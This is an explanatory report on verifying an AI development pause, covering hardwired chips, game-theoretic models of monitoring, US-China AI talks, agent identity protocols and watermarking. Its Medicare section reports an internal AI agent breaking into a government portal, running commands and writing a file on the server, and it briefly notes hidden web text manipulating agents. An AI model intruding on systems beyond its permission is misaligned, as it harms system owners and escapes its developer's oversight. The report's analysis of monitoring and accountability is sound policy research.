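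Inference-only chips can also contribute to training. A developer evading limits on training could use them to generate the answers that reinforcement learning needs and save its scarce training-capable chips for updating the weights.

The most secure option is a chip that can run only one approved model. Such chips already exist. *Hardwired*, an article on the Toronto start-up Taalas, describes a chip with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into its circuits. Taalas claimed the chip produced about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published an independent test. Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion would need about 125 such chips at the same density.

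A fixed model is also hard to repair. The Finnish trade publication ETN notes that correcting or replacing it requires a new chip, which would be a serious problem if researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model. The Taalas chip has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Engineers could use adapters to fix a flaw, but users could also use them to remove safeguards.

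Companies have had little reason to buy such chips because better models appear so often. Eichengreen and his co-authors reply that a pause would change this, since a model that stays at the frontier for ten years is worth building into silicon. The efficiency gains are limited, though, because *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a chip with fixed weights doesn't need to fetch them from memory but still has to move the model's intermediate results around.

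Investors have already reacted to much milder proposals. In September 2026, after leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent in a day and Intel's fell 6 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in the business, since customers would keep using existing models. That argument would be weaker under a hardwired pause, which would end production of Nvidia's main products. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that such a pause might also turn companies that already had the best models into protected monopolies, and they call for regulation to prevent this.

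More efficient training is probably the greatest threat to a long pause. If the computing needed to train a model as capable as Astra halved every year, it would fall by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, and a job that once took 100,000 chips would take about 100. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing a paper on catching illegal training runs, suggests that every policy may have a point at which runs become too small to police. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore considers a regime that would also restrict research on AI capabilities and distributed training. It adds that governments would have to monitor small clusters too if dangerous models could run on them. The objection about surveillance would then be much harder to answer, because the rules would reach universities and small businesses as well as the largest data centres.

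## When checking a rival's compute slows a race

Suppose the United States and China could each confirm that the other's data centres were not training a new frontier model. Whether this would slow them down depends on why they were racing. If each government races only because it fears that the other will, reliable information could end the race. If each would race even when certain that the other had stopped, the information would not help, and might even tempt one of them to pull ahead.

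### Two kinds of race

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, separates these cases by their payoffs. Countries A and B each choose to pause or race. The table shows how much A values each outcome, in arbitrary units. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A's choice | If B pauses | If B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 40 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 50 | 10 |
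| Race, in an assurance game | 30 | 10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 10 each, although both would prefer the 40 each they would get if both paused. Proof from inspectors that B had paused would not help on its own, because A would still get 10 more by racing than by pausing.

In the assurance game, A wants to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 40q to A and racing is worth 30q + 10(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one half. If a verified statement about B's compute raised q from 30 to 60 per cent, A would switch from racing to pausing.

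The two games differ only in the value of racing alone, which depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks racing is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country in an AI race could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of AI far more intelligent than people. Loss of control would hurt the winner too, so a government that takes it seriously sees less to gain from winning. But they quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's 2024 proposal to develop AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The two governments may therefore have different payoffs, and if one of them would race regardless, the other has little reason to pause.

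### How likely detection must be

In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring helps only if a country that is caught cheating ends up worse off than if it had complied. Let G be what it gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G, which gives p ≥ G/(G + L).

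In the table, A gains 10 by racing while B pauses. If B finds out and races too, A's payoff falls from 40 to 10, a loss of 30. With G = 10 and L = 30, p must be at least 10/40, or 25 per cent.

This is encouraging for anyone designing monitors, because inspectors would not have to catch every violation. However, a country that cheated anyway would escape detection three times in four. The threshold also rises with the value of a secret lead. If a government valued the lead at 270 units instead of 10 because it thought the lead would let it dominate the world, p would have to be 90 per cent.

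The equipment affects p, but L depends on what the other country does next. That country must learn of the cheating in time to respond, and the cheat must expect a response. In the table, B would rather race than be left behind, so its threat to resume racing is believable. A government that thought a race would almost certainly kill everyone might prefer to keep waiting, and a less cautious rival could exploit this.

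False alarms are another problem. Suppose a monitoring system has a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation. Over three years, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30 per cent. If the rivals have agreed to respond to a violation by resuming the race, a false report could restart it.

### Knowing how strong the rival is

Information about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The chance that the winning team's AI is safe equals the level of care that team took.

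In a model with two teams, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its level of care, which also runs from 0 to 1, and each team values only winning without a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a care level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50 per cent. With less care, a team would win more often, but the extra wins would not make up for the extra disasters.

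If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead, because if it took more, the weaker team could overtake it by taking less. The gap between two randomly drawn capabilities averages a third, so the average care level is a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Knowing both capabilities makes disaster less likely when one team is far ahead but more likely when the race is close, and close races are more common in this model.

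The fastest team always wins in this model, however small its advantage. If luck mattered more, a team would gain less by being slightly less careful. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager used a 2024 model of races between countries to work out how much safety countries choose when they know more or less about one another's capabilities, and how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is.

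Neither result is an argument against verifying a pause, since knowing a rival's strength is different from knowing whether it has kept a promise. But a full account of a country's chips and computing jobs would reveal both its strength and its compliance. A monitor that only confirmed that no training run had exceeded a limit would reveal much less about how close the race was.

But keeping capabilities secret also has dangers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that people assess its capabilities imprecisely. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. Better information might make such a war less likely even if it led developers to take less care.

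### Transparency that exposes too much

Monitoring can also threaten the country that agrees to it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack it.

For example, suppose country B's inspectors would have to visit 60 per cent of country A's data centres to be reasonably confident that A was complying with a pause, while A believes that showing more than 40 per cent would expose its military plans. No level of inspection would satisfy both, even if both wanted the pause and intended to keep it.

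Military data centres are the hardest AI sites to check. *The Closing Window* notes that a state that honestly tracks all its chips still has to convince rivals that none are hidden at sensitive sites. Devices that report only a verdict, such as the replay facility described earlier, would reduce what inspectors learn about the work inside, but they would not hide the building's location or power use, which an enemy could use to choose targets.

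As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal nothing about the state's models, but the state would lose all the economic benefits of running them.

### Gan's agreement clock

The economist Li Gan also considers cost and time in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep acquiring chips, doubling their compute every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so their capacity for research doubles every year.

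If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version with a constant speed of research,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research. If copying supplies 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress, u is 4. With δ at 13.4 per cent, the catch-up time is 1.61/0.134, or 12 months.

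This catch-up time is the leader's response window, in which it must discover the cheating and restart its own programme, assuming the restart is instant. The window shrinks during the pause because the follower has more chips each month with which to resume. It is 8.61 months after a 12-month pause and 5.74 months after a 24-month pause, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

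Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a mutual pause, 3.2 to racing alone undetected, 1.0 to a mutual race and 0.6 to being left behind. A side that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it and resumes racing. Under the deterrence condition, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent.

In the model, discoveries happen at random while someone is cheating, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when m = 0.383/w. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m.

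| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Their preference switches to racing in month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months.

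Cooperation would last longer if the agreement also committed the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verified this, because the pause would be safer and therefore worth more. In Gan's illustration, this reduces the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Such a commitment might require rivals to work together on safety, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that this carries its own risks.

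Without the safety commitment, halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the planned pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not agree to pause at all. A leader that needed two months to restart could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

Gan's calibration is illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. It treats being overtaken as a serious defeat, although in the same calibration a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Treating it as a defeat makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable,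 for example because a country could use it to attack.

Small changes in the payoffs can also change the game. In Gan's example, a country that races alone faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both governments put that chance above 34 per cent and nothing else changed, they would value racing alone less than a mutual pause, and they would be in an assurance game. At much higher risks, the threat to restart the race is not believable. In Gan's simulation, a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so at first the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

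Agreements between near equals are even harder. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at any point.

The effect of growing compute seems to be the part of the model most likely to hold up with better data, and it is also why the proposed hardwired pause would stop production of training chips.

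When monitoring is good and cheap enough, a country that expects its rival to comply does best by complying too. But if each expects the other to cheat, both still race, and this remains an equilibrium because neither would gain by changing course alone. Monitoring therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which cooperation still depends on each country believing that the other wants the agreement to work.

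### Missing tools or missing trust

The best argument for working on verification is that lasting restraint is hard to imagine without it. A government that slows down alone risks falling behind, so *The Closing Window* concludes that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification. In Gan's simulations, a limit on monthly risk that applies only to the leader lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. This happens because the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous.

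Governments might be able to start checking a rival's compute with simple tools, before anyone has perfected the verification devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware. It compares hiding a large training run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. Deterrence may also require only modest detection rates.

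But if simple inspection would work, the obstacle for governments is political, as the article's title implies, rather than a lack of tools. Politics also held up the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, if Van der Vink and Paine are right that verification was largely a pretext for delaying it.

Distrust creates more than one obstacle, however. If a government fears that its rival would cheat, better monitoring directly addresses that fear. If it fears that inspectors would spy, ordinary monitoring makes the problem worse, and only tools that keep the measured information secret can help. If it wants to win and believes it can, no tool will make much difference unless cheating also has serious consequences.

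Distrust therefore seems to be the main obstacle at present, but that is a weak reason to postpone the technical work, because relations can improve faster than engineers can design and test a monitor. *The Closing Window* classes a refusal to accept international verification as reversible, but considers continued progress in training efficiency almost impossible to reverse. It says the same of creating a catastrophically dangerous model, because a state could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy.

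### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but public statements give no sign that they have discussed how to verify each other's compute. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

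A few days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither mentions inspections, chip counts or limits on training.

An incident channel could still be useful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would let an official explain quickly, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe the official. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control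 treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Bessent described somewhat broader aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control. Sharing test methods could help with verification later, since the two countries would need to agree on a test before a rule could require it. But sharing methods would not show whether either country had applied them to its most powerful model.

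Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation intended to suppress AI.

Bessent gave one more specific result, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua for a more general version, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Such a promise would be very hard to verify by monitoring compute, because a military decision may need only a few chips, and a record of their calculations would not show whether an officer had really considered the decision.

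Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for such controls, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3, while halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9. On these rough figures, chip controls would give the United States little extra time to respond to a secret advance, and they may make China less willing to admit inspectors.

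The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). A small joint trial of monitoring equipment, on one rack of chips in each country, would commit neither government to a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a similar trial in 1988, when they monitored one nuclear explosion in each country, two years before the US Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

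## Identity and authentication protocols for AI agents

Monitoring a data centre gives little information about what AI agents do on other people's computers. When an agent visits a website, the site's owner sees a series of requests that could have come from a person, a search engine or an attacker's script. The owner can't tell who is responsible for the agent, what its user has allowed it to do, or whether other sites have banned it. Agents that deal with each other have the same problem.

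Websites' older ways of recognising a program work badly. A program normally gives its name in a field called the User-Agent, but anyone can enter any name there. A site can also look at the internet address a request comes from, but a cloud company's customers often use addresses that belong to the company. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adds that a developer who buys its own block of addresses pays a lot and may inherit a previous owner's bad reputation.

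### IDs and delegated permissions

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and co-authors (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with a model. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier refers to a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about all 747s. An ID for the model alone would be too coarse, because the same model may be working for thousands of users at once. They think IDs are most useful where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers a weaker label that would reveal only that some AI agent was involved, so people would know they were dealing with a machine but not where to complain.

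*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes how investigators could use IDs after something goes wrong. If an agent had created sub-agents, an ID could link their actions to the original agent. A company could then stop only the agents causing harm, much as an operating system can stop one program by its process ID. But attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular users' agents.

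An ID doesn't show what an agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses this by building on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. The user logs in to the calendar service and approves the app's request, and the service gives the app a token, a string of characters that allows limited access. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a second token with information about the user. The paper proposes extending the system again so that tokens also identify the agent and the authority its user has delegated to it.

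Without changes, OAuth fits agents poorly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, it assumes a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to a single app. An agent may work while its user is away and hand part of its task to another agent. Developers then tend either to let the agent reuse its user's token, which makes its actions look like the user's, or to give it a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

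*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), one proposed repair, would make every service check the whole chain of delegation. No member of the chain could pass on more permission than it held. This rule is sensible but not enough to control spending. An agent with a limit of $100 could give two sub-agents limits of $60 each, and together they could spend $120. Somebody, most likely the payment company, therefore has to keep a running total.

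### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy running shoes for at most $100 by Friday. The details differ between protocols, but a purchase with signed permissions would go roughly as follows.

1. **Permission.** The user's phone displays the limits, and when the user approves them, it signs them with the user's private key. The permission includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the permission can't use it without the agent's private key as well.
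2. **Offer.** The agent finds a pair for $84, and the shop sends it a signed offer with the item, price and delivery date.
3. **Order.** The agent signs an order and sends it to the shop with the permission.
4. **Checks.** The shop checks both signatures and confirms that the price and date are within the limits and that the user hasn't cancelled the permission. It also needs a bank or similar institution to vouch that the first key really belongs to the user.
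5. **Payment.** The bank or card company repeats the checks, deducts $84 from the $100 allowance and pays the shop.
6. **Record.** The shop and the payment company keep the permission, the offer and the order in case of a dispute.

If the shop had charged $140, the record would show that the shop should have refused the order. If the user denied authorising any purchase, the signature would show that their phone had approved one. A dispute is harder to settle if the agent buys children's shoes for $84, because the purchase is within the limits and every signature is valid. The user's instructions may have been vague, the agent may have misread them, or hidden text on a web page may have manipulated the agent. The signed record doesn't show which of these happened, so settling the dispute would require the agent's logs.

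### What the industry protocols cover

No single protocol covers the whole purchase.

| Protocol | What it does | Written by | Governed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization | Lets an agent log in to a tool or data source, using OAuth | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation |
| Agent2Agent | Lets agents describe themselves to each other and exchange tasks | Google | Linux Foundation |
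| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Carries the user's signed permission through to payment | Google, with more than 60 partner organisations | FIDO Alliance |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Shows a shop that Visa has approved the agent | Visa, with the internet company Cloudflare | Visa |
| Web Bot Auth | Links a web request to a developer's published key | Engineers at Cloudflare and Google | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |

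Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 as an extension of Agent2Agent and MCP, according to *What is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)?*, an anonymous guide. In April 2026 Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the donation as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, the new version lets agents make purchases while the user is away, based on instructions the user approved in advance.

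The alliance set up two working groups at the same time. One will develop ways for users to delegate actions to agents securely. The other will write payment specifications, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The tech site Doolpa reports that OpenAI joined the alliance and will co-chair the first group.

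Partner lists are much longer than lists of working deployments. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, described AP2's adoption as early pilots and found no verified production use by an outside company. Web Bot Auth seems further along. According to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check signatures. These examples don't show what share of agent traffic is signed.

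### What a Web Bot Auth signature proves

Web Bot Auth matters most for websites that require neither an account nor payment. A developer publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The developer's agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block requests linked to that address.

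Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page requested or any data sent. Anyone who intercepts it can therefore reuse it on the same website until it expires, which should be within 24 hours. If someone steals the private key, the developer can remove the public key from its list, but websites will accept the stolen key until they next refresh their copies of the list.

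The protocol also does little to help a website find out about earlier bans. A website can block an address, but the developer can register another, and the protocol gives websites no way to share their opinions of an agent. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes tracking the reputation of bots. Websites may treat a well-known address better than an unknown one, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep using its address but doesn't give a fraudster one.

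### The work of the standards bodies

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed the Web Bot Auth group in October 2025. At a meeting that November, several participants objected to the first documents and asked for a definition of the problem and its use cases. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, but it did not accept Meunier and Major's text as an official working draft until 1 September. The draft's status page showed no submission for approval at that point.

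Other IETF groups are working on related problems. In July 2026 the group responsible for OAuth was still hearing presentations on use cases and gaps for agents. Another group was close to finishing a format for credentials that identify running programs, and the people drafting it hoped to finish before the next meeting.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is working on "on-behalf-of" token exchange, in which an agent exchanges a user's token for a new one instead of impersonating the user. But as of April 2026 there was no standard format for a chain of delegations. *AI Identity* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards this gap as an obstacle to adoption by businesses.

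In February 2026, NIST released a short concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepted comments until 2 April. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote the paper for a NIST centre that builds model systems from commercial products, so the project is more likely to show businesses how to combine existing protocols than to produce a new one. NIST asked, among other things, how to audit agents and how to prevent someone from later denying an agent's action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk planned for November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

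The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded in November 2025 that it was too early to judge whether agent identities would be effective or practical at scale. A year later, there are more drafts and working groups but little published evidence that the tools prevent harm.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia gives some idea of what these protocols would do in practice. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public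 reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent also visited three other Australian government websites, but officials said it used only public information there, according to BOL News.

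OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said that investigators would also examine why government systems missed the breach.

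If the agent had signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, the portal's logs would have linked them to OpenAI, and an official who noticed something odd could have contacted the company that day. An ID for the instance would also have helped OpenAI find the right run among billions. But nobody at Services Australia noticed the intrusion, so they would have had no reason to look up the signature. A credential would not have shortened the 29 days either, because by then OpenAI knew that the agent was its own.

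A signature would not have kept OpenAI's agent out, because the portal was open to the public and the flaw was in the server. Limiting the agent's permission to public statistics might not have helped either, because the harmful instructions arrived through the interface meant for requesting those statistics. A minimum signature would have shown that the agent contacted the portal, but it might not have shown what instructions the agent sent, because covering the body of a request is optional.

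This assumes that the agent would have presented a credential. An agent that ignores other restrictions may omit it, or its developer may never have issued one for internal training. The portal would then have received an unsigned request, like most requests on the web. Meunier and Major say that a website's operator can infer nothing from a missing signature, not even whether the visitor is a machine, and that their protocol is meant for honest clients that want to be recognised. A public website could require credentials from everyone, but then people would have to identify themselves to read government statistics.

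A better solution would be for the developer to take the choice away from the agent. OpenAI could have its network equipment sign every request that leaves its training systems, much as the gateway proposed for data centres would process all outgoing traffic. This would work as long as the agent couldn't send requests by another route and OpenAI was willing to be identified, since an outsider can't easily tell that a company has left some of its traffic unsigned.

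### Anonymity, small developers and gatekeepers

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warn that websites could also misuse a reliable way to identify agents by blocking bots that act in the public interest. A government might block a program that tracks police activity, for example, or an employer might block one that checks job adverts for discrimination. Rescorla and Barnes propose an alternative that lets a website confirm that an agent is trustworthy without learning which agent it is.

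In their design, an agent's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks that the operator meets a published condition, such as being a registered company, and issues a signed endorsement. The agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof (the idea behind the warhead check described earlier) that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. The proof includes a code that stays the same whenever the agent uses the endorsement at that website within a set period, but differs between websites. The website can therefore limit how many requests each agent makes, and other websites can't use the code to track the agent.

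Rescorla and Barnes admit that the design gives up allow lists, ban lists and audits of individual agents. If the Medicare agent had used such a credential, Services Australia would have learned only that some endorsed agent had visited, and the anchor could not have identified it. Their draft has had little security analysis.

A third approach would hide an agent's owner from the websites it visits but allow someone to identify the owner after a serious incident. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which calls this method "split-knowledge binding", argues that accountability doesn't require revealing identity and that China has built a national system on this principle. How much anonymity such a system provides depends on who can combine the information each party holds. If one government can order all the parties to cooperate, users have no protection against that government.

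These protocols could help or hurt small developers. Publishing a key is far cheaper than buying a block of internet addresses, and Web Bot Auth requires no prior relationship between developer and website. But website operators who can reliably recognise OpenAI or Google may admit them and block every developer they don't know. Anchors could create another barrier if they charge fees or accept only registered companies.

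Identity protocols for AI agents could also give large internet companies more control. Rescorla and Barnes think that a small website couldn't realistically run its own anchor, because agents' operators wouldn't bother to register with it. A content delivery network, which handles traffic for many websites, could run one and could refuse to register an operator. Cloudflare runs such a network, helped to write Web Bot Auth and already checks signatures for its customers. Visa would have similar influence over shopping agents if many shops admitted only those it had approved. Under its charter, the IETF group is supposed to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and consider the effects on the openness of the web, but it can't control which agents a website admits.

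### Commercial aims and structural effects

Developers built these protocols mainly for commerce and for managing web traffic. AP2 lets a shop accept an agent's order with some assurance of being paid. Meunier and Major's aims include controlling access, preventing impersonation, offering bots a different level of service and complying with transparency rules.

When many agents act for many owners, nobody can reliably trace an action to the party responsible. The protocols address this structural problem, but developers' incentives may work against a solution. Websites can block an agent that identifies itself more easily than one that imitates a human visitor, so a developer that signs its agents' requests could lose out to competitors that don't. No developer can change this alone. Websites would have to treat signed agents better or get better at detecting unsigned ones, and the IETF group's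 charter excludes the second task.

A bank can refuse to make a payment without a valid permission, so both honest and dishonest agents need a credential. Private accounts and paid services can also refuse access to agents without one, so delegation protocols are likely to be more effective in these settings than on public websites like the Medicare portal.

Even if every agent had a valid credential, their combined actions could still cause harm. The trading agents in the earlier example could crash the market while each stayed within its user's limits. Their signed orders would help investigators work out afterwards which agents had traded and for whom. To prevent the crash, an exchange would need another safeguard, such as a rule that halts trading when prices move too fast.

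## Watermarks and content provenance built by AI developers

AI developers have marked some of the images and text their systems generate for several years, whereas agent credentials are too new to have much of a record. Developers built the main marking tools before any law required them, and the European Union and California have since made marking compulsory. The problem is partly structural, because one company's marks don't stop someone from making a fake with a competitor's generator that leaves images unmarked. The company that marks its images may also lose customers to those competitors.

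### Signed records for images and other files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from. A program that follows the standard writes a record of which tool made the file and when, adds a hash of the content, and signs both with the developer's private key, so anyone can use software to check whether the file has changed since. Makers of cameras and photo-editing software use the same standard, so a record can also describe changes to a real photograph.

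Signed provenance records are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the ordinary steps that can remove or break them. A screenshot is a new file with the same picture and no record. In May 2026 OpenAI therefore added a second mark to its images, Google DeepMind's SynthID, which is a watermark in the pixels. The watermark is more likely than the record to survive a screenshot, but it holds much less information. According to the technology news site TechInformed, a watermark can also help software find a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere.

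OpenAI has a public tool that checks images for both marks. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, because an AI-made image may have lost its marks or come from another company's generator.

### The statistics of a text watermark

People usually copy text without the file it came in, so developers hide the mark in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method that favours words on a secret list, which changes at every step. (Models actually choose tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.)

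1. The model gives every possible next word a score, as usual.
2. A random number generator, started from the words just before, puts a fixed share of the vocabulary on the list. With a secret key, only the developer can reproduce the list.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of each listed word, and the model picks a word.
4. Later, a detector with the key reconstructs the list for each position and counts how many of the words in the text were on it.

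A person who writes without the key will use listed words only as often as chance predicts. The standard detection score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, measures how far a text departs from this:

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of words, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list, and g is the number of listed words in the text. Suppose a text has 200 words, the list covers half of the vocabulary, and 140 of the words are on it. Chance predicts 100, so

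z = (140 − 100)/√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7.

About one in 100 million unmarked texts would score this high. The 2023 paper considers a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. The score depends heavily on the text's length, as the table shows for texts in which 70 per cent of the words are on the list.

| Words in the text | Listed words | z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 |
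| 100 | 70 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 280 | 8.0 |

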